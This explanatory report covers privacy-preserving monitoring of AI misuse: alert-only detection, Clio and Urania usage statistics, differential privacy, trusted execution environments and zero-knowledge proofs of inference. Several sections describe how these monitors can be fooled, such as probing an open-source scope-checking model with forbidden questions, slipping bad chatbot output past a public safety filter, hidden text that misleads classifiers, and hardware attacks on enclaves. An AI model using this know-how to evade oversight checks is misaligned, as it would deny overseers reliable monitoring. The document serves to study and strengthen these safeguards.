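Suppose OpenAI receives the alert "cyberattack, high severity" for a bank's account. A thief could have triggered it, but banks also pay specialists to attack their own systems to find weak points. Because real attacks are rare, most alerts will probably be false. Without the text of the conversations, OpenAI can ask the bank for an explanation, restrict or suspend the account, or give notice that it will start storing content. Suspending a hospital's or bank's account over a false alarm could do serious harm, so OpenAI has a strong reason to accept a plausible explanation.

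A provider that sees only a category and a severity level also can't warn the victims, because neither includes their names. Pogorelec describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which attackers targeted about 50 organisations, using an AI agent that passed tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. A provider that could read those conversations could look for the targets' names and contact them.

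False alarms may also be harder to fix. Under EFS, nobody uses customers' text to train classifiers. If a classifier keeps mistaking a bank's security tests for attacks, Anthropic may not learn why unless the bank volunteers examples.

According to Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Anthropic originally wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has since agreed to let the customer hold the case. Gogia thinks ZDR moves the work of investigating to the customer but doesn't remove it.

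Attacks that use several customers' accounts are another difficulty. Both companies justify their systems partly by the need to connect activity across accounts. This is fairly easy when the accounts belong to one customer, because their records are in the same store. It is much less clear whether the software compares conversations from unrelated customers, and neither company explained this when it announced its system. That comparison would require some description of one customer's private text to leave that customer's store.

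Providers can still compare the data they hold themselves, such as alert categories, times, payment details and network addresses. If five unrelated companies trigger the same rare alert on the same night from the same address, the provider has good reason to suspect one attacker. But an attacker who uses different addresses and gives each account a harmless-looking piece of the job may trigger no alerts. With EFS, Amazon and Google also run their own detection separately, so an attacker who split the work evenly between them might leave only half the pattern with each.

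### Missing measurements

Neither company's announcement included a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or a count of the attacks its system had found in early use. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its developer documentation now refers to one. DeepLearning.AI reported in early September that neither company had published an independent audit or its criteria for judging activity unsafe.

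A useful test would plant attacks split across several requests in the traffic of companies that had agreed to take part. Researchers could compare how many the classifiers caught one request at a time, how many the software caught by searching customer-held records, and how many Anthropic's reviewers caught with access to the text. The difference between the first two results would show what storage adds, and the difference between the last two would show what human readers add. The companies disagreed about both quantities over the summer, and researchers could publish them without revealing any real customer's conversations.

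Customers also need to verify that the software sends out only an alert. Gogia thinks this kind of detection is entirely feasible and that the hard part is verifying it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, proposes encryption and remote attestation as stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. An update could change what the software looks for after a customer has checked it.

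## What can usage statistics show without exposing anyone?

The systems that OpenAI and Anthropic built for business customers look for individual attackers. Many safety questions are about users as a whole, such as whether requests about weapons are becoming more common. A provider can answer these from group totals, without anyone reading the conversations behind them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented tool for this, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude.

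### From conversations to categories

Suppose someone asks Claude for help with a letter to a landlord in Leeds about damp. Clio first has a small model answer set questions about the conversation, such as what language it is in and what the user wants. The model is instructed to leave out private details, so one answer might be "write a complaint to a landlord". A second program turns that answer into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard method then groups the conversations whose lists are close together, so this one might be grouped with several hundred other housing complaints.

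Clio then drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. A model then checks the descriptions and removes any that contain private information. Analysts see only the descriptions that pass and the size of each group.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a company can afford to do it often. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category.

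Tamkin and colleagues also used 5,000 real conversations to test how much private information remained at each stage of processing. They counted anything that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. About 10% of the raw conversations contained such information, compared with 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the final group descriptions. The scoring was done by a model that had been 98% accurate on a separate test, in which the private examples were harmless descriptions with invented private details added.

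Clio limits who reads conversations, but it doesn't reduce what Anthropic stores, because it needs the raw text as input.

### Finding misuse with the protections off

Clio has found misuse that was invisible in any single conversation. In one large group of requests, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke Anthropic's rules, but together they showed that someone was running a network of automated accounts to produce spam, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Clio also exposed accounts reselling access to Claude and others using an identical complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play.

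Anthropic uses a different version of Clio for safety work. It keeps small groups and descriptions that contain private details, and a few authorised staff can trace its results back to individual accounts and read the flagged conversations. Clio's record against misuse is therefore evidence for centralized monitoring with good search tools, but provides little evidence of what anonymous statistics could achieve.

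Checking a company's safeguards is a better use for statistics, because it requires no names. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged each group of conversations with a separate model's rating of how worrying the group was. The classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

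### Outside researchers

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft now publish similar studies, based on research questions they chose themselves. OpenAI sorts ChatGPT conversations into preset categories and reports only totals that cover at least 100 users. Google's ATLAS project analysed 15 million interactions after removing identifying details, and Microsoft has studied the health questions people ask its Copilot assistant.

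Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that used Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. They wrote the questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only categories and their sizes. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work, defined as work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

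The researchers were free to publish findings that Anthropic disliked. But Anthropic reviewed every category first and altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study, telling the researchers which ones and why. It mostly shared categories that described misuse, but withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards, with good reason, since publishing them would help others do the same. An outsider trying to judge how well the safeguards work would therefore have missed some of the most useful evidence.

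Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against using group sizes to measure how common a harm is. If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in all of them. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories, with an option for "nothing notable".

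### Attacks on the summaries

A summary can reveal private details if it follows users' wording too closely. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted fake email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable text in 3,000 invented conversations, which were then summarized in groups. When the summaries quoted example conversations, planted text appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Dropping groups with fewer than 25 conversations and automatically deleting anything that looked like an identifier stopped all of these leaks, but cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The test favoured this defence because the deletion rules included patterns that matched the planted text.

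Attacking Clio takes more effort because its summaries don't quote users. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public dataset. The attacker knows a few facts about the target and plants conversations designed to be grouped with the target's and to make the group's summary reveal the target's illness.

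In runs with about 1,000 conversations, the attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and guessed only when a summary appeared to contain the answer. These guesses were almost always right. The attacker could guess for 17% of targets when the copy of Clio ran on Claude models and for 65% when it ran on Qwen models, which Clio's instructions were not written for.

When Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's final privacy check on 163 summaries from which they had recovered an illness, it rejected none of them. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score, often on the grounds that age, gender and common symptoms are general information. But a combination of these details can identify one person.

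The attack worked less well on larger datasets. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations but only 2% among 100,000. Real studies are even harder to attack because they use random samples. If a study samples 250,000 of 100 million conversations (an invented total), the target's conversation has a 1 in 400 chance of being included, and the attacker must plant 400 conversations, on average, to get one into the sample.

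Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when Annamalai and colleagues reported it, but considers the attack impractical. It announces a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations, and staff review the results before release. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the data from the 2026 pilot. In two weeks they could not identify any user, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. They did not test planted conversations because they worked only from the published data.

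An attack on a typical user therefore seems unlikely to succeed at present. But this depends on sample size, secret dates and attentive reviewers, and nobody can calculate how much protection these provide together.

### Hiding one person in a count

Clio's protections are heuristics that usually work but come with no guarantee. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that these protections depend on how well a language model follows an instruction to omit private details, which could change with the next model. Differential privacy does give a guarantee, which holds whatever an attacker knows or plants in the data.

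The simplest way to add the noise to a count is the Laplace method, in which small errors are more likely than large ones. The typical error (the standard deviation) is

√2 / ε,

where ε is the privacy budget. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. At ε = 1 the typical error is about 1.4.

Suppose 1,000 people asked a chatbot about a certain poison last month, each in one conversation. The provider might publish a count of 999 or 1,002. The chance that the count is off by more than 5 is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, so a reader can be confident that about 1,000 people asked.

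If the true count is either 0 or 1, depending on whether a particular person asked, the provider might publish 1 in either case. At ε = 1, no published figure can be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely in one case as in the other. A reader who thought there was an even chance that this person had asked could become at most 73% sure, and a reader who started at one in a million could reach at most about 2.7 in a million.

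The protection weakens with repetition. If the provider published such a count every week for a year, a reader could average the 52 figures and reduce the typical error to about 0.2. The average might then reveal somebody who asked the same question every week, if the rest of the count stayed constant. Budgets therefore add up, and 52 reports at ε = 1 use a total budget of 52.

### Urania and its loss of detail

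Urania, developed at Google, applies this approach to summaries like Clio's. It groups conversations using a method that adds noise to the centre of each group. It then adds noise to the group sizes and drops the small groups. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common. Another model writes the group's description from those keywords alone. It has no access to the conversations, so an instruction planted in one can't make it reveal any of them.

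Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's results. Each budget in the table is the sum of the parts they used for each step.

| Total budget ε | Most that one conversation can multiply the probability of any result | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | No limit | 91% |
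| 17 | About 24 million | 72% |
| 14 | About 1.2 million | 46% |
| 8 | About 3,000 | 27% |
| 5 | About 150 | 8% |

As the budget dropped from 17 to 5, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300 and the descriptions became vaguer. Urania used the label "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology" for a conversation in which a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian.

Even the strictest of these settings gives a weak formal guarantee, but the guarantee describes the worst case, and the noise can still help in practice. When Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania at a budget of 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident guesses were right, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. Kairouz helped develop Urania, so a test by people with no stake in either system would be useful.

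Google has since used Urania with a much stricter budget. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, studied 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to make or edit images, without looking at any image or individual prompt. They sorted the conversations into about 800 groups and reported how often people in each group did things like remove an object or change the lighting. The total budget was at most 0.04, so one conversation could change the probability of any result by only about 4%. This small budget was probably possible partly because the conversations were randomly sampled from a much larger set, which gives each user some protection before any noise is added.

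This guarantee covers one conversation, but many people have dozens. If 20 of a person's conversations were in the sample, the limit for that person would be e^(20 × 0.04), or a factor of about 2.2. At a budget of 5 per conversation, the limit would be meaningless.

Researchers are trying to recover some of the lost detail. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) explains that rare categories disappear because their counts fall below the threshold that protects privacy, especially when a study divides its privacy budget among many questions. The system has a model use general knowledge to suggest categories that may be missing. On one public dataset, its accuracy on factual questions about the conversations was 12.7 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method. A regulator could similarly require a category for requests about biological weapons, so that it would appear in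 the report however rare such requests were, although the count would still be noisy.

### Testing a company's claims

Suppose a company says that no more than one conversation in 1,000 asks for help with hacking. An auditor could test this with a noisy count from a random sample of a million conversations. If the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, the count should be about 1,000. Random sampling would typically shift it by about 32, while the noise added for privacy at ε = 1 would shift it by only 1.4, so the added noise barely affects the accuracy of a check on overall use.

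Classifier errors matter far more. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms in this sample, enough to account for the entire count. The auditor would need to measure that error rate, for example on invented conversations or ones that users had agreed to share.

The auditor also has to trust whoever does the counting. Differential privacy protects users from the readers of a report, but it doesn't stop a company from leaving out awkward conversations or publishing a false total. The company could even blame small discrepancies on the added noise. According to Chen and colleagues, Google has developed a version that summarises conversations inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). This could help show that a company ran the agreed program.

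Accurate statistics could show a regulator that requests about nerve agents had doubled since the spring, or that a new safeguard had reduced them. They could not reveal that one person was close to making a nerve agent. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that even Clio, which adds no noise, is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Better engineering can't remove this limit under differential privacy, because a statistic that reliably changed when one dangerous person used the service would reveal whether that person had used it, which differential privacy rules out.

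## Can secure hardware prove what a monitor does?

A bank that lets an AI company's software search its stored conversations has to trust that the software sends out only alerts. People whose conversations go into a usage study also have to trust the study's software. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a chip that even the machine's operator should not be able to look into, can replace part of this trust with evidence of which program received the data. That evidence doesn't show that the program works well, and it is weakest when the company under suspicion owns the machine.

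### From the chip's key to the customer's data

Suppose a hospital wants to check that a provider's monitoring program looks for cyberattacks and reports only the type of attack. To support this check, the chip maker builds a different secret key into each chip at the factory and issues a certificate for it. Anyone can use the certificate to tell a genuine chip's signature from a fake.

When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, beginning with the firmware and ending with the monitoring program. The chip keeps a running fingerprint, called the measurement, which software can add to but not overwrite. Each new piece changes it by the rule

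new value = H(old value ‖ H(next piece)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Every value depends on all the earlier ones, so a different operating system produces a different final measurement even if the monitoring program is the same.

The hospital's computer then asks for a report and sends a random number with the request. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, its firmware version and the random number. Without the random number, the provider could reuse a report saved from when it was running the expected software.

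*OpenPcc* (2026), an open design for private AI services, has the customer's computer check three things about the server's report. The signature must be valid. The contents must meet a policy, which might require that the measurement is on a published list and that debugging tools are off. The report must also contain a hash that covers the server's public encryption key. Without that hash, someone between the customer and the server could pass on a genuine report, substitute their own key, and read everything the customer sent.

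The hospital's computer encrypts the conversations and sends them only after these checks. The provider can protect its model in the same way, by releasing the decryption key only to a machine with the right report. Gloria Z, who studied TEEs as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that a machine must not accept data before the checks are done. If it does, private material sits for a time in a system that nobody has verified.

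The measurement describes the software the machine loaded, which may differ from what it runs later. An intruder who takes over the running operating system can alter programs the machine has already measured. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) proposes a small supervisor inside the TEE that checks what the program writes to memory as it runs. The signed report is valid only if the program passed every check.

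### Reading the code behind the fingerprint

A matching measurement shows only that the machine loaded the program with a certain fingerprint, so a program that emailed every conversation to the provider's marketing department could still have a valid measurement. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it produces that fingerprint.

Confirming that a hash matches the source code is difficult because machines run a compiled version, and two people who compile the same code often get slightly different files with different hashes. A reproducible build avoids this by fixing the exact version of every tool and library, so that anyone can produce an identical file. Gloria Z notes that this is not yet normal practice. A common substitute is to have an outside service such as GitHub compile the code and sign a statement about it, but the hospital then has to trust that service.

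A provider could also show auditors one version and use another for a particular target. To prevent this, it can publish the fingerprint of every release in a public log, and customers' computers can refuse any version that isn't listed. A provider that made a version to spy on one hospital would then have to publish that version's fingerprint too.

Each update to a monitoring program changes its fingerprint, so reviewers have to review the program again, which is a burden when the software changes every week. AI companies also don't want to publish code that reveals how they run their models efficiently. Gloria Z thinks the model's internal numbers could stay secret without harming the audit, but is less sure that anyone could judge the software after seeing only part of it.

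### Private AI clouds

Several large companies already run consumer services on this pattern. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. WhatsApp's Private Processing lets Meta's AI perform tasks such as summarising unread messages, and Google has a similar service called Private AI Compute. The companies built these systems to keep themselves from reading users' data, but a safety classifier could run inside the same protected environment.

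Outsiders can check some of these services much better than others. According to *OpenPcc*, Apple publishes the software its servers run but only part of the source code and build process, so researchers can inspect the software but can't rebuild it. Google publishes neither the software nor the source code. Apple also designs the chips and runs the authority that certifies them, so a user who distrusts Apple has no independent party to rely on.

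*OpenPcc* uses an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics chip that anyone can buy, and a service run by Intel signs one report covering both. The tests used Llama-3 8B, a small model, on one server. Adding the protections to the service increased the delay before the first word by a median of 6.7% across 16 combinations of prompt length and workload, and by 29% in the worst case, a single very short prompt. Text generation slowed by a median of 3.8%. Fetching a new hardware report took about two seconds, but the customer's computer can reuse a report for up to five minutes.

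The relative delay shrinks as the model's workload grows. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), which describes a Stanford prototype, reports an added delay below 1% for a model four times as large with long inputs. Delay is therefore a weak reason to refuse this kind of protection, at least for models that fit on one graphics chip. The largest models run on many chips, so the protection has to cover all of them and the connections between them.

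The *OpenPcc* prototype's checks accept a processor whose security firmware is out of date. Gloria Z argues that verifiers should treat older versions as insecure as soon as the manufacturer has fixed a known flaw.

### A monitoring plan that both sides sign

A private AI cloud offers users evidence that nobody is reading their conversations, but the operator of a safety monitor has to show that it looks only for certain things. This is difficult because the same classifier can search for discussion of bioweapons or for political opinions, depending on a few sentences of instructions that the customer never sees.

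*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes that both sides sign the instructions. *Auditor in a box*, a longer essay by one of the designers, explains the procedure.

The customer and the AI company first agree on a plan that sets out what the company may ask about the conversations, which open-source model will answer, and what form the answer will take. The TEE then creates a public key and a private key. It publishes the public key alongside its hardware report, and the private key never leaves the TEE in readable form. The company encrypts each conversation with the public key and stores only the encrypted version, which it can't read.

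To search the conversations, the company sends the TEE the signed plan, the encrypted records and a question. Software in the TEE checks whether the question is within the plan. If it is, the model answers it, and the TEE releases only the agreed output, which can be as little as one yes or no. The company needs a new signature from the customer to ask a question outside the plan.

In the designers' example, a user uploads her chat messages, and the company may ask only what share of them are about work. The TEE checks the question, sorts the messages, applies a minimum group size of three, and releases the totals.

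The systems that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in 2026 leave the stored conversations with the customer, even when the customer is the attacker. This arrangement would fix that weakness by having the company hold the records, so an attacker can't delete them, but the protocol has its own weaknesses.

The most serious gap is that the company has the readable conversation before encrypting it and could keep a second copy. The signed plan controls only what happens inside the TEE. *Auditor in a box* acknowledges this kind of gap in its discussion of audits, and suggests that an outside auditor with broad access should return regularly to check that the company isn't doing the same work elsewhere. Running the chatbot itself in a TEE would be a stronger remedy, since the company's staff would never have the readable text.

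A language model also decides whether each question is within the plan. The signatures fix the rule's wording, but the model has to interpret it. Because the model is open-source, a dishonest company can practise on its own copy until it finds a forbidden question that the model accepts. A dishonest customer can likewise practise misleading the classifier with text hidden in a conversation. The essay suggests choosing at random among several models and letting each side add a secret filter, which makes cheating harder but reintroduces code that only one side has seen.

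Limiting each answer to one bit (yes or no) restricts what a single search can reveal, but several searches together can reveal more. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ possibilities, or about a million, which may be enough to identify one customer. A plan must therefore limit the number of searches as well as the size of each answer.

A customer who gets a false alarm can appeal inside the TEE. For example, the customer could propose a second question whose answer shows that a suspicious reference to a public figure is really the name of a product. A public record of failed appeals would expose anyone who kept making small changes until the alarm disappeared. *Auditor in a box* concludes that appeals allow the classifier to be more sensitive. That seems optimistic, because dangerous conversations are so rare that most alarms would probably still be false, and each false alarm would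 create work for a customer who had done nothing wrong.

The prototype can run example plans in a real TEE, but it is only a demonstration. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, and nobody with a motive to break the protocol has seriously tested it.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a similar system, in which an AI auditor in a TEE reads private files and answers true-or-false questions about them. A small model can run entirely inside the TEE but may not be good enough for difficult judgements. The system can instead consult a leading model such as GPT or Gemini, but that sends some of the private data to another AI company.

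Hardware can also support monitoring of what AI agents do, rather than what people type. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a test environment for regulators in which a program in a TEE compares each of an agent's actions with a list of what the task requires, and blocks any action that isn't on the list. The hardware evidence added less than 1% to the running time. Checking whether an agent tried to use a forbidden tool is fairly easy, but deciding whether an action complies with a privacy law requires interpretation. *KNOX* uses a language model for this, and the model's verdict can be wrong even if the record of it is signed.

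### Proof that a safeguard ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a narrower system, which provides evidence that a chatbot's response passed through a particular open-source filter. The developer runs the filter in a TEE on Amazon's cloud, along with a program that controls everything going in and out of the chatbot. The chatbot's instructions can stay secret.

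In tests, the checks caught every attempt to change the filter's code, the signed document or the response. The tests covered simple tampering, not attacks on the TEE itself. Running in the TEE made responses and filtering 34% slower on average, and producing the signed document added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $138 a month instead of $7.50. That is a small expense for a business but might discourage a hobbyist.

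The evidence that the safety filter had run was much more reliable than the filter itself. In the tests, the filter, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe material, and 41% of the items it flagged were harmless. A user could therefore receive a dangerous answer along with valid proof that the filter had run. A dishonest developer can also study the public filter and design a chatbot whose bad advice gets past it. The paper warns developers not to advertise the system as "proof of safety".

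The tests also ran Llama Guard and the chatbot's main model on outside services, not in the TEE. The signed document could show that the program was built to send the text to those services, but users had to trust the services to run the right models. A provider could avoid this by running the filter on protected hardware too, at a higher cost.

### Ways the protection fails

Some attacks need physical access to the machine. In September 2025, KU Leuven announced that its researchers and colleagues in Birmingham had extracted protected data from Intel and AMD servers using a homemade device that cost less than €50. The attack, called Battering RAM, leaves no trace, and the researchers say it is hard to fix because the weakness is in the design of the hardware.

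Battering RAM and a similar attack called WireTap worked only on machines with an older type of memory. In October, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue extended the approach to the newest machines with an attack called TEE.fail. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, the equipment costs about $1,000 and the attack can extract the keys that sign hardware reports. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for software that never ran. According to the researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek, the attack also undermines reports from NVIDIA's graphics chips, which depend on the main processor's protection.

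Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out that TEE.fail also requires control of the core of the machine's operating system. This is an obstacle for someone who has only physical access to the machine, but not for a company that runs it.

Intel's official response, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that its product is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. AMD gave a similar answer. The position is reasonable for ordinary cloud computing, where customers trust the cloud company to physically secure its data centers and mainly fear hackers. It is much less reassuring when the cloud company itself has to prove its compliance.

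Other attacks use only software. Some use side channels, which are indirect clues, such as the time a calculation takes, that reveal something about protected data. Researchers found software flaws or side channels in Intel's or AMD's protections every year from 2023 to 2025. Manufacturers can usually fix these flaws with updates, although some fixes slow the chip. *OpenPcc* excludes side channels from its security claims, so its results don't show how well it would resist them.

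Side channels also create a conflict for inspectors. Chips have counters that record how much work they do, which could help an inspector check that a company's declared work matches its actual use. Gloria Z notes that researchers have used the same counters to extract secrets from TEEs.

The measurement can also leave something out, even when the chip works perfectly. The security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system and, according to Gloria Z, identified incomplete measurement as a major source of vulnerabilities. A program may read settings when it starts, such as whether to keep a record of each request. If the measurement doesn't cover those settings, the operator can change the program's behaviour without changing the fingerprint. For a monitor, these settings could include the list of subjects to look for. Gloria Z thinks such gaps may be the most likely way for these systems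 to fail, and exploiting them requires no special equipment.

Encryption inside the chip doesn't hide metadata such as the time and size of requests, which may let someone watching the network identify a user. Apple sends requests through a relay run by another company, so that an intruder on Apple's servers doesn't learn the user's internet address. An attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the server to link a user to a request.

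Finally, the reports can be trusted only if nobody misuses the chip maker's keys. Anyone who can use those keys to certify a fake chip can produce valid-looking reports for any software without owning a real chip. A customer can't detect the forgery by checking signatures, because the signatures would be genuine.

### Which opponents the hardware stops

| Opponent | What they can do | Does a well-designed TEE stop them? |
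|---|---|---|
| Curious employee | Log in as an administrator | Yes, if the measured software allows no logins or exports |
| Careless operator | Leave a server or storage account open | Mostly; outsiders find encrypted data, but a bug in the program can still leak text |
| Hacker who controls the operating system | Run software attacks on the TEE | Usually, if the firmware is up to date |
| Data-centre technician | Attach a device to the machine | Not reliably |
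| Provider that owns the machines | Tamper with them for as long as it likes | Not if it is determined |
| State that holds the chips | All of the above, and perhaps put pressure on the chip maker | No |

Secure hardware is thus better at protecting customers from a provider's staff than at proving that the provider itself is honest. A TEE could stop an employee from looking up a former girlfriend's conversations where a written policy might not. But a company that owns the data centre and wants to hide what its monitor really does has the physical access that Intel and AMD exclude from their security promises.

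A provider that rents machines from a cloud company would need that company's help to tamper with them. A provider with its own data centre would probably have to involve several employees, any of whom might disclose it. These obstacles may be enough for a contract between an AI company and a bank, but not for a treaty between rival states, where the government under inspection controls the building, the staff and possibly the chip maker. Even a TEE that nobody has broken provides no evidence about undeclared work on other chips.

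### Checking the chip itself

Gloria Z concluded in June 2026 that "the biggest problem is hardware auditability". Anyone with the right skills can read open-source software and rebuild it, but customers can't do the same with a processor, so they can't confirm that the manufacturer designed the protection correctly, added no backdoor, and kept its keys safe. Letting an inspector into the factory would help, but everyone else would then have to trust the inspector.

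Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for the security parts of chips, and some open designs are already used in commercial products, including Chromebooks. An open design lets rival companies or states look for flaws in the same circuit. They still need a way to check that the factory built that circuit and that nobody else has the keys. One proposal is to derive each chip's identity from tiny physical differences that arise in manufacturing, so that the manufacturer doesn't have to create and install a key.

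Gloria Z expects commercial demand for private AI to pay for much of this work, since companies that want to sell confidential services have to solve many of the same problems. But a company selling a private chatbot has to satisfy customers who worry about hackers and nosy employees, and gains little by also making the system able to resist a foreign government.

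## Can a company prove compliance mathematically without revealing its data?

Secure hardware requires customers and regulators to trust the chip maker instead of the AI company. A cryptographic proof requires trust in neither, because anyone a company gives it to can check it on an ordinary computer, regardless of who controls the machine that produced it. By late 2026, researchers could produce such proofs for large language models, using several dozen times as much computation as running the model. But these proofs cover only exact statements about numbers, so they can't directly show compliance with most safety rules, which are about what happens in the world.

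### One statement, step by step

Take the statement "there is a model with this published fingerprint which, given this input, produces this output". Let c be the fingerprint, x the input and y the output. The verifier sees all three. The weights w, the billions of numbers that make up the model, stay secret. The company has to show that it knows weights for which

Commit(w) = c and F(w, x) = y,

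where F is the agreed procedure for running the model.

The company has to prove that it "knows" suitable weights, meaning that it actually holds them. Proving only that such weights exist would prove almost nothing, because a fingerprint is much shorter than a model. A vast number of possible files therefore share each fingerprint, even though nobody can find two of them.

The company publishes c in advance. When the input arrives, it runs the model, records every intermediate result and commits to that record, which prevents later changes. The proof system then turns the record into polynomials, which are formulas such as 3z² + 2z + 7. It builds them in pairs that are identical if every step was correct and different if any step was wrong. The verifier picks a random value of z and checks whether the two formulas in each pair give the same result.

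A single check can be enough because two different polynomials of degree d (the highest power of z) agree at no more than d values. If the verifier picks from N values, a false claim passes with a probability of at most

d / N.

With d = 2²⁰ (about a million) and N = 2¹²⁴, this is 2⁻¹⁰⁴, which is negligible. In practice, the random value is usually a hash of the company's commitments, so the company can produce the proof by itself but still can't learn the value before it has fixed its record.

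Soundness means that a dishonest company has almost no chance of getting a verifier to accept a false statement, such as a claim that a small model's answer came from a large one. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing about the weights except that the statement is true. The company achieves this by mixing random numbers into the record before committing to it, so that the few values the verifier sees carry no information about the weights. Some of the fastest proof systems are sound but not zero-knowledge.

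This version of the statement suits customers, who already know their own question and the answer. A regulator who shouldn't see either would need a different version, in which the company publishes only a fingerprint of the conversation and proves that a safety classifier with a known fingerprint labelled the conversation "harmless".

### Proofs of a model's answers

*AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, singles out proving which version of a model is running as a feasible and commercially valuable use. Such a proof would let an auditor tell whether a company is serving the model that outside evaluators tested or a modified version to which their results no longer apply.

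In 2024, a system called zkLLM brought these proofs to language models with up to 13 billion weights, taking up to 15 minutes per proof. According to a comparison in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a 183-kilobyte proof for the smaller Llama-2-7B, and a verifier could check it in 2.4 seconds.

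In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a much faster system. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion for each token. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are about 18.8 megabytes. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests using it to detect a reseller that secretly substitutes a cheaper model or an attacker who tampers with the output. The paper also says such proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

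*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a rival system, reports that FlashProve processes about 111 tokens a second on one H100 chip. FlashProve works on passages of 1,024 tokens in batches of 24, so each passage takes about nine seconds on average. Proving one passage from each of 100 million conversations a day would require roughly 10,700 of these chips running around the clock. A provider could feasibly prove a random sample of conversations, but hardly all of them.

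Sable took 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip to prove a 4,096-token passage on Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights. That is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs about 6.4 cents. The proof is 141 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. However, Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a secret model, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

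Much smaller proofs are possible. *NanoZK* (2026) splits a model into layers and produces a proof of 3.2 to 3.7 kilobytes for each half of a layer. The bottleneck is attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another, because proving it takes longer as the model gets wider.

All the full proofs of language models described so far need whole numbers, but AI chips use rounded decimals, for which the order of addition matters. For example, a chip that kept three significant digits would round 1,001 to 1,000, so 1,000 + 1 − 1,000 would give 0, while 1,000 − 1,000 + 1 would give 1. The company therefore has to build a whole-number copy of its model and prove what the copy does. Sable's copy and the original had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's copy disagreed with the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

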